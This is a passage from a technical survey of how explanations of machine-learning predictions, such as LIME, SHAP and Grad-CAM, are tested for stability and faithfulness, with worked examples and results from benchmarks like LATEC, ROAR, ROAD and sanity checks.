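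Someone who can make 19,600 calls may therefore learn more from two explanations with different fillers, each using 50 calls per patch, than from one explanation using 100. If the two heat maps differ by much more than their standard errors, a better estimator won't resolve the difference, and the user has to decide how to represent a missing patch.

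## Whether repeated explanations agree

People who explain the same prediction twice can get different heat maps. The right response depends on what changed between the runs.

| What changed | What a different result can mean | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| the random seed | the scores contain estimation error | more masks |
| the reference data, from which a marginal filler draws its values | the value function itself changed | a larger reference set |
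| the input, slightly | the model, the explanation or both are sensitive at this point | checking how the model's output changed |
| the model, through retraining | the two models rely on different inputs | explaining only the model in use, or averaging over several |
| the method | the methods answer different questions | choosing a method for the purpose |

### Measuring agreement

In the racket example, an estimator that uses one random order and its reverse could produce these two runs:

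| | Word | Racket patch | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Run 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 − 6 Σ r² / (d(d² − 1)), where r is the difference between a unit's ranks in the two runs and d is the number of units. It is 1 when the orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Here the patch and the court swap places, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

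Top-k overlap is the number of units in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. The top-2 lists contain three different units and share only the word, so their overlap is 1/3. Both lists rank the word first, so the top-1 overlap is 1.

The local Lipschitz ratio is for small changes to the input. It divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs, and takes the largest value over all inputs x′ near x:

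L(x) = max over x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

The explanations from the two runs above are 0.21 apart. If they were for two photographs 0.1 apart, the ratio of explanation distance to input distance would be 2.1. The ratio has no natural acceptable limit, because it depends on the scales of the scores and the inputs.

### Random seeds and reference data

On tabular data, KernelSHAP usually replaces removed features with values from a sample of reference rows, so a new run can draw new rows as well as new masks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on four datasets and five types of model in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every prediction five times, with 100 reference rows per run, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. The table shows their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data,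 with randomly drawn rows.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with a different top feature | Predictions whose top feature ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The paper opens with a more extreme case, a German Credit applicant to whom a model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Two runs of the explanation for that applicant had no feature in common among their top three. For the median applicant in the dataset, however, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

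The distances between the score vectors were small throughout. With 100 reference rows, almost none exceeded the level Hwang and colleagues expected from randomly allocated scores. Many features had nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them. The rankings for confident predictions also varied, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they varied more than those for uncertain predictions for several types of model.

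Hwang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the masks from that of the reference rows, but their settings allow a partial separation. KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 masks, enough to cover every mask for datasets with ten features or fewer, such as Give Me Some Credit. The variation on that dataset must therefore come from the reference rows, and raising their number from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the whole training set as reference data removed the variation. On German Credit, which has 65,536 possible masks, the top three still differed in about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks, probably because the masks were sampled.

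Another remedy is to use 100 cluster centres of the training data as the reference data, which made repeated runs nearly identical. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. The cluster centres define a different value function, so the runs agreed with each other but estimated different Shapley values from those defined by the full training set.

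Explanations of images and text often replace hidden parts with a fixed filler, so only the masks vary between runs. The closest case in the study is a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, explained using 1,024 masks, or fewer than four per feature. The top feature differed in 34–38% of pairs of repeated explanations, and the top three differed in 78–84%. The reference rows also varied, so not all of this disagreement is estimation error, but repeated explanations of an image with 196 patches and only two masks per patch could easily disagree as often.

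Fixing the random seed would make every run identical but wouldn't make the scores more accurate. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead. This can be slow, since one of their runs, over 9,000 predictions, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. But with a fixed filler, someone who has time for 10,000 masks can split them into five runs of 2,000 and average the scores. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and the spread between the runs shows which differences in the ranking to ignore.

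### Making LIME repeatable

LIME draws a new set of masks on every call, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that Lee and colleagues saw LIME colour an image's superpixels differently from one run to the next. LEMON's explanations also vary between runs.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many masks are enough. The test is based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages over random samples vary. Suppose two superpixels have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28, and the gap between them has a standard error of 0.02 with 1,000 masks. If the true gap is 0.02, a new run of the same size will reverse their order about 16% of the time. Using 4,000 masks halves the standard error and reduces this to about 2%. If the gap were only 0.002, reaching 2%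 would take about 400,000 masks, and it would be more sensible to call the two superpixels equal.

*GLIME* (2023) traces part of the instability to LIME's weights. At a kernel width of 0.1, a mask that keeps half of the superpixels has a weight of 0.014, so a thousand such masks count only as much as 14 at full weight. The penalty that keeps the coefficients small then dominates the fit. The GLIME-Binomial variant builds the weights into the sampling by drawing masks close to the original more often and counting each one fully. It needs far fewer masks for the same stability and still approaches the same coefficients as LIME. Other variants sample small continuous changes around the input. They explain a different neighbourhood, so their scores can differ from LIME's however many samples they use.

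### Small changes to the input

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and proposed the local Lipschitz ratio to test this. They applied LIME and SHAP to a linear classifier and a small neural network trained on the same two-dimensional data. The explanations of neighbouring points were stable for the linear classifier but varied considerably for the neural network.

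Later theory connects this to the steepness of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of removing units. C-LIME's Lipschitz ratio is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the size of the noise. More noise lowers this limit, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area. Khan, Hill and colleagues prove related guarantees for SHAP and other methods in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022). The more likely the model is to be smooth around an input, the more likely neighbouring inputs are to have similar explanations.

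Both lines of work consider very small changes. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) used changes that a camera or website might make. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise and applied JPEG compression. They tested four attribution methods on four image classifiers, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS-COCO and CIFAR-10. The methods included Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activity in a late layer of the network, and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

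Their main rule is to compare two explanations only if the predicted class stayed the same. If a rotated dog becomes a "cat", the heat map ought to change. The rule is sensible but still lets through pairs in which the model's confidence fell from 95% to 40%, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest a limit on such changes as a next step. These are their averages for ImageNet, where 1 means perfect agreement:

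| Method | Structural similarity of the maps | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The paper reports rank correlation on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation, which makes its figures look better. LIME's score of 0.58 on that scale is a correlation of only 0.16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take the score as a sign that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well, which seems too generous.

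Grad-CAM's lead is also partly due to its coarse maps. The paper describes no step that rotates the maps back before comparing them. When a photograph rotates by 15 degrees, a point 80 pixels from the centre moves about 21 pixels, so a detailed map that followed the object perfectly would still appear to have changed. In the convolutional networks, each cell of Grad-CAM's map is 32 pixels wide, so many cells would hardly change. The top-100 overlap doesn't suit LIME, because all the pixels in its highest-scoring superpixel have the same score, so any choice of 100 among them is arbitrary.

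Some of the other figures need checking. One table implies that, on average over the five changes, at most 41% of pairs could have kept their predicted class, but another gives 63% for ImageNet. On MS-COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each classifier's output layer and apparently didn't train the new one, so those predictions mean little. The rule about unchanged predictions is more useful than the ranking of methods.

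Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index that covers several kinds of change:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small changes. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data, and successive moments in a time series. With noise added to the input, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, had drifts of 0.95 on brain recordings, 0.76 on movement data and 0.98 on electricity demand. That gives an index between 0.51 and 0.57.

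An index of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, however. The two runs of the racket example are 0.21 apart, which gives an index of 0.82. Writing the same scores as percentages makes the distance 21 and the index 0.045. Sengupta and colleagues leave images out of their main table because drifts in so many dimensions aren't comparable with the rest. The table also contains a negative drift, which is impossible for an average distance. For successive moments in the electricity data, random scores had a drift of 0.006 and SHAP had one of 0.88, so the random scores came out as far more reliable than SHAP on this version of the index.

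### Retrained models

Training usually involves randomness, so two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed. On their two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones it generally changed them less.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, proves that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. It is about rankings of features by their average importance over a whole dataset, not about explanations of single predictions. It defines three properties of a ranking:

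- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose income matters more than the debt ratio in one model, and less in another trained on the same data. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. To be stable, it must also put income first for the second model, but then it isn't faithful to that model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for both models.

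The proof is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Correlation between the features is not enough to guarantee this. In the preprint's synthetic credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but kept the same order across 25 models, because one was clearly more important. Real loan data from Lending Club had no unstable pairs either. The training also has to be random. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds when its random sampling of rows and columns was switched off.

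The preprint surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each, to find out how common the problem is. It counts a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. One pair is enough, even if its features are unimportant, so datasets with many features meet the definition easily. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

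The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. It puts the chance of detecting one at 60% in one place and 32% in another. But a sample of 20 can also make a stable pair look unstable. If a pair changed order in only 5% of all models, it would exceed the 10% limit in about 8% of such samples. A dataset with 30 such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time, if the pairs varied independently.

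All 77 datasets are tabular, so the 68% can't be applied to heat maps of photographs. The preprint includes one small test on text, using the language model DistilBERT fine-tuned with five seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent token pairs, but the test measured attention weights instead of Shapley values. For medical images, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite a study by Arun and colleagues in which several gradient methods gave substantially different maps after retraining.

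The preprint's remedy is to average importance scores across at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features whose scores remain close. In a simulation of loan refusals, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of rejected applicants, and averaging gave each of them a single answer. Averaging makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which features predict an illness. But a rejected applicant has a better claim to an explanation of the model that rejected her, even if the explanation of another model would have been different. And few teams could afford to retrain a large vision-language model 25 times to get a steadier heat map.

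### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers used the interviews to develop measures of disagreement, including how many top features two methods share and whether the methods rank those features alike. They argue that practitioners have little basis for deciding which explanation to trust.

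Different scores can still lead to the same conclusion. In the racket example, Shapley values, LIME's default coefficients and removing one unit at a time all give the same ranking. In harder cases the conclusions differ, as they did with SHAP and nuSHAP on handwritten digits.

Sampling more masks can't resolve disagreements like these, because the methods estimate different quantities. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This could help if it produces a simpler model. But it changes the model that needed explaining, and two methods can still agree on a wrong explanation, for example if both fill masked regions with black and this distorts the model's output.

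### When an explanation should change

Suppose a model answers a question from a photograph when a light sensor reads above 0.5, and from the caption otherwise. The photograph and caption both clearly support "yes", so the output is 1 either way. When the reading falls from 0.51 to 0.49, all the credit should move from the photograph to the caption. Shapley values do this if the sensor reading is always left in place when they are computed. Their Lipschitz ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, is then 1.41 / 0.02, or about 71. Because the prediction stays the same, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's rule would keep this pair and count the change as instability. A method that always split the credit equally would have a ratio of zero, even though it would be wrong at both readings.

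Sengupta and colleagues also show that a stable explanation can be uninformative. An explanation that never changes gets a stability index of 1, but a simple model built on the features it selects has no predictive power (an R² of −0.0002). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives an index of only 0.21 over time, but a model built on the features this method selects reaches an R² of 0.87. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reports a similar result for logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct scores are known. LIME was the least stable of the three methods tested but the most accurate.

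Instability therefore counts directly against an explanation only when the model, the input and the value function stay the same, as when only the masks change. If the input or the model changes, the explanations may differ because the model's behaviour changed, so that has to be checked.

In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan tries to automate this check for images. The method masks random superpixels thousands of times and records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time. It then tests whether both are sensitive to the same superpixels. An explanation that never changes can't do well on this test. However, reversing the sign of every score wouldn't change the result, because the test measures only how much the ranking of the scores changes. Tan left out LIME and similar methods because explaining thousands of masked images with them would take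 too long.

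## Tests that remove the inputs ranked highest

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model, so researchers also check the scores against the model's behaviour. The usual test removes units from highest score to lowest and records how fast the output falls. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The group for removal guided by the scores had 75 publications, second only to tests with a known correct answer, which had 119.

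### Deletion and insertion

A deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of units removed. The usual summary is the area under the curve, or simply its average height, and lower is better. For the tennis photograph, with the question left in place, there are two possible orders:

| Order of removal | Whole picture | One part removed | Both removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
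| racket patch, then court | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| court, then racket patch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

A lower average is better, so explanations that rank the racket patch above the court score better on this test. The question has to be left intact because removing the word "racket" first would reduce the output to 0, and the order in which the patches were removed would then make no difference.

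An insertion curve starts with everything removed and adds the units back from the highest score down, so a higher average is better. Adding the racket patch and then the court gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.63, while the opposite order averages 0.57. These are the same averages as before, swapped between the two orders, because insertion with the same filler produces the same masks as deletion from the lowest score up. Many papers therefore describe both tests as deletion, with either the most relevant or the least relevant units removed first.

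Both tests use only the order of the scores. An explanation that gives the racket patch 0.2 and the court 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.01. The tests also cover very few masks. Deleting 196 patches one by one takes only 197 model calls, so a good result gives little information about how the model behaves on other masks.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often test a short list of highlighted words instead of a full ranking. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, so a low value is good.

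Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "dull" and "overlong". If the probability is 40% without those words and 90% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Longer lists of highlighted words tend to improve both scores, so a fair comparison needs lists of equal length.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't always mean a bad explanation. If the review also contains "tedious", the model may still classify it as negative after "dull" is removed, even though its original prediction used both words. Dembinsky and colleagues give the same warning about removal tests in general. Redundancy between an image and its text causes a similar problem.

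### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It uses the scores to predict how much a change to the input will lower the output, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ_j e_j φ_j − ( f(x) − f(x − e) ) )² ].

Here e is a random change to the input x, and φ_j is the score of part j. If the change removes parts of the input, the predicted fall in the model's output is the sum of their scores.

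In the racket example, the output falls by 0.3 without the racket patch, by 0.1 without the court and by 0.7 without either. With the question fixed, the Shapley values of the two parts are 0.45 and 0.25. Three explanations that all rank the racket patch first then get different results, averaged over the three removals:

| Scores | Racket patch | Court | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
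| removing one part at a time | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| best possible fit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

Infidelity measures how well a linear surrogate fits. Exact Shapley values can do worse than other scores on this test, for the same reason that they had a lower R² than a fitted line. The result also depends on how the input is changed. Many implementations add small random noise instead of removing parts of the input, which tests the model's slope around the input. A method that explains the effect of removing whole patches may then score badly because it wasn't designed to measure that slope.

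### Is the model reacting to the hole?

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may fall because the masked input looks strange, and not because the model has lost information it was using. In the earlier example, the output without the racket patch was 0.8 with painted infill and 0.2 with a black square. The averages of the deletion curves are then:

| What covers the racket | Racket patch first | Court first | Difference |
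|---|---|---|---|
| the original example | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| painted infill | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| black square | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

With the black square, the racket-first ranking looks clearly more faithful. With the infill, the test can't separate the two rankings at all.

Pixel flipping, a common version of the test that removes single pixels, makes the problem worse. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows this by adding a random order of removal to a comparison of methods such as Grad-CAM. The output fell partly because the pixels' information was lost and partly because removing isolated pixels left a speckled pattern. A method that scatters its highest scores across the image can therefore get a better result than it deserves.

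Replacing removed pixels more carefully helps only partly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that ran the test on two image classifiers, used a simple infill to avoid visible artefacts. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest made the output fall by far the most steeply at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs with changes that people barely notice but that make a model fail. The highest-ranked pixels affected the output strongly, so the explanation was faithful in a narrow sense. But someone who wants to know which object the model recognised would learn little from them.

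### Retraining the model: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2018. The method removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy can't be due to unfamiliar images, because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way.

A weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the original. A network retrained on tennis photographs without rackets would learn to rely on the court, and its accuracy might hardly fall. This would show that the court contains enough information for the task, but the original model may still have relied on the racket. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways.

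The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If an explanation outlines a racket accurately, removing those pixels leaves a racket-shaped hole that the new model can learn to recognise, so the accurate explanation gets a poor result. Blurring a heat map often improves its ROAR result, although blurring can't add any information about the model. The test also takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 training runs for a single model and dataset.

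### Hiding the hole: ROAD

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that information leaking through the shape of the removed area strongly affected the results. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), keeps the original model and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area hard to detect. With this filler, different versions of the test agreed with each other more often, and skipping the retraining cut computation by up to 99%.

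Like blur, however, averaging the neighbours can leave behind information the test was supposed to remove. A single missing pixel, for example, is easy to guess from the pixels around it. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that, despite the earlier improvement in agreement, ROAD was no more consistent than simple fillers on a wider range of models and datasets.

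### Removing from both ends

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treat the order in which pixels are removed and the choice of what replaces them as separate problems. Replacements range from an average colour to infill from a diffusion model, and benchmarks that use different ones rank the same explanation methods in contradictory ways. Removing the least influential pixels first, instead of the most influential, adds to the disagreement.

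Their remedy is to run the test in both directions and subtract one curve from the other. If a filler lowers the output by the same amount wherever it is placed, the effect cancels. The difference column in the racket table shows this measure. It ranges from 0 to 0.20 because the black square disrupts the model's output only when it covers the racket, and subtraction can't remove an effect that depends on location. The measure should work well for models that respond to any hole in much the same way, but the choice of filler still matters.

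### Adversarial filler: AIM

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, take the filler from an adversarial copy of the input. To make the copy, they change the whole input in ten small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, and set the size of the change so that the model does no better than chance on the complete copy. They then copy the altered values into only the parts that an explanation ranks highest, or only those it ranks lowest, and compare the two curves.

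The two directions of removal should give the same result when the ranking is random. If they don't, the test is measuring something other than faithfulness. With AIM, the gap for random rankings was generally closer to zero than when the removed inputs were replaced with zeros or a ROAD-style filler.

Changing the filler also changed which method ranked as most faithful. Hsieh and colleagues tested images, two representations of audio and three of brain recordings. In all six cases, the top method under AIM differed from those with zeros and with the ROAD-style filler. Zeros and the ROAD-style filler gave the same top method in four cases. On audio spectrograms, the top methods under the older fillers were among the worst under AIM.

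Hsieh and colleagues also compared how the methods ranked under each filler when the highest-ranked inputs were removed first and when the lowest-ranked were removed first. AIM's two rankings agreed more closely than any other filler's in 30 of 48 settings, but in only five of the nine image settings. They note that a filler that leaves information behind can also produce consistent rankings, so agreement alone doesn't show that a test is unbiased.

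AIM is probably also biased, in favor of explanations that rank inputs by gradient size. Its attack follows the model's gradients and changes each pixel by a small amount, so the damage from one pixel is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient. In four of the five audio and brain-recording cases, a method based on absolute or squared gradients won. On images, however, plain gradients came last, so the advantage can't be decisive. The comparison included neither LIME nor SHAP, and AIM can't test a model whose gradients are unavailable.

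### How LIME and SHAP did on images

The largest comparison that includes both methods is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They computed 326,790 heat maps with 17 methods and evaluated them with 20 measures, 11 of which test faithfulness. For ordinary images, they used three datasets (ImageNet, retina scans and satellite photographs) and three classifiers. The table shows ranks from 1 (best) to 17. IROF is a deletion test that removes whole superpixels, and Occlusion covers one region at a time.

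| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD | Average of 11 faithfulness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 14.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 16 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 14.3 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 9.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |

LIME came last on both insertion and deletion, and KernelSHAP came second to last. Klein and colleagues advise against using either on high-dimensional inputs.

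Part of the gap seems to come from the tests. The benchmark's six coarse methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and GradCAM++) all did better on IROF and ROAD than on insertion and deletion. IROF removes whole superpixels, so fine detail within a superpixel gives no advantage. ROAD fills holes from their neighbours, so removing scattered pixels does little damage. Detail helps more on insertion and deletion, and LIME's maps have none inside a superpixel. But LIME and KernelSHAP came below Grad-CAM, which is also coarse, on all four tests in the table, so coarseness can't explain the whole gap.

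DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP had the best average ranks of all 17 methods, although they estimate Shapley values, as KernelSHAP does. They use the model's gradients or internal activity, while KernelSHAP relies on superpixels and a sample of masks. KernelSHAP's poor results are therefore probably better evidence against those approximations than against Shapley values. The choice of superpixels alone can make a large difference. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) states its main finding in its title, and *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) argues for masks that fade out towards the edges of each segment.

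LATEC's ranks also don't show how faithful a method is in absolute terms, because they only compare the 17 methods with each other. LIME could be last and still be far better than a random ranking. It was clearly better than random in a test with fewer inputs, a table of shipments with 47 features. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) found that replacing the top five features moved the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points with SHAP's ranking and 16.3 with LIME's, compared with 4.7 for random features.

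LATEC shows a similar contrast between point clouds and three-dimensional medical scans. Point clouds describe objects as sets of points in space and have fewer dimensions than photographs. On point clouds, LIME had the best average faithfulness rank of 14 methods, at 5.2, and KernelSHAP averaged 7.0. On the medical scans, both had an average rank of 8.8 among 17 methods, about the middle.

### How far the rankings transfer

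Klein and colleagues also tested whether their faithfulness measures agreed about each method more than random ranks would. On images, the measures did so in 44% of cases on average. The figure was 78% for KernelSHAP and 56% for LIME, so the low ranks of these two methods are among the more dependable results. It was 33% for Integrated Gradients, which ranked first on deletion and 12th on ROAD, so reporting only one of these tests could make the method look excellent or mediocre.

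Studies disagree on whether the rankings of explanation methods carry over to other models. Klein and colleagues combined many measures and found that the rankings usually carried over within one type of input. Duan and colleagues compared eight methods on six architectures and four datasets, and found that rankings differed greatly between models, datasets and versions of the test. The rankings were consistent only between successive stages of training the same model.

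In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also found large differences. They tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and the image half of CLIP, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets. They averaged each method's ranks over six measures. Four of these remove or restore parts of the image in order of score, and the other two are infidelity and sensitivity to small input changes.

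Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods overall on ViT. On CLIP, which differs from ViT only in its training, it came second to Occlusion. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for ImageNet but 7.78 for CT scans. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the best method for eye scans on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT. A hospital that relied on an ImageNet benchmark could easily choose an explanation method that works poorly on its own scans.

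The benchmark doesn't include LIME or SHAP. Occlusion is the closest substitute because it also needs only the model's outputs, and its first place on CLIP is mildly encouraging for both methods. The averages need some caution because Kowsar and colleagues rescale every heat map to run from 0 to 1 before testing it, which changes infidelity but not the order of the scores. In the racket example, rescaling would turn Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25 into 1 and 0. Their infidelity would then rise from 0.015 to about 0.20 unless the software scaled them back.

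### Text

The evidence for text is more limited, and some of it concerns a different property. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared six techniques, including LIME and SHAP, on five models, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, that judged the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. LIME best matched the words people had marked as important, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on the largest model. Attention weights were the most stable, and relevance propagation did best on contrastivity. SHAP did not come first on any of the four measures.

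LIME scores well, but the score measures plausibility. None of the four measures removes the highest-ranked words to see whether the prediction changes. The removal tests in ContextCite and ProxySPEX are more direct evidence, but they don't give separate results for LIME and SHAP on the same language models.

### When the explanation and the test share a filler

Blücher and colleagues point out that Shapley-based explanations and the tests that evaluate them both rely on removing features. If both use the same filler in place of the removed features, they can share its faults.

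Suppose covering the court with a black square lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, instead of to 0.8 as with the original filler. A method that covers one part at a time with black then gives the court a score of 0.4 and the racket patch 0.3. In a deletion test with black squares, where a lower average is better, this ranking does well because the output averages 0.53 when the court is removed first and 0.57 when the racket patch is removed first. With the original filler, the averages are 0.63 and 0.57, so the same ranking does worse than the reverse order.

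Some tests are circular. One version replaces one image patch at a time with filler and measures how well the resulting drops in the model's output correlate with the explanation's scores. An explanation that uses those same drops as its scores gets a perfect correlation, regardless of how the filler affects the model.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) may contain a milder case. It modifies RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the model's outputs over random masks, to cope better with unrealistic masked images. On ResNet-50, the modified method, RISE+, improved the ordinary deletion result by 14% and the result on Deletion+, the paper's own version of the test, by 25%. Deletion+ may be better at detecting a real improvement, but the 14% gain is the safer figure because the ordinary test wasn't designed alongside the method.

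LIME and KernelSHAP came last and second to last in LATEC, and circularity doesn't explain these results. Both methods score units by removing them, so a filler shared with the deletion test should have helped them.

A test that uses the same filler as the explanation can show whether the scores describe the chosen value function well, and a poor result may be due to too few masks or a bad linear fit. Testing whether the explanation depends on the filler requires a different filler, preferably several. Each test should also include a random order of removal for comparison, because a filler that makes the output collapse no matter which inputs it covers will make every explanation look good.

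## Tests where the correct answer is known

When an explanation does badly on a removal test, either its scores are wrong or the filler confused the model. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by setting up a case where they already know what the model relies on and checking whether the explanation matches.

### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares heat maps for a trained network with maps computed after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. The randomized network relies on nothing it learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, though its output can look like a convincing heat map.

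They scrambled the weights one layer after another, from the output back to the input. They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for images of digits and clothes. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

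| Method | Effect on the heat map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | changed |
| Grad-CAM | changed |
| Guided Backpropagation (gradients with the negative signals removed) | no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two methods above it multiplied together) | no change |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input | looked similar, but the signs of the scores no longer matched |

The result in the last row occurs because background pixels in an image of a digit are 0. Multiplying the image by any gradient, even a random one, therefore gives 0 in the background and non-zero scores on the digit. The resulting map shows the digit's shape, and someone who sees only the sizes of the scores could easily mistake the map for a real explanation.

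### What the scrambling test can't show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation may have failed the sanity check because of the images used. A digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a map that highlights it both times could be right both times. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, they placed two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that the result depends on the task.

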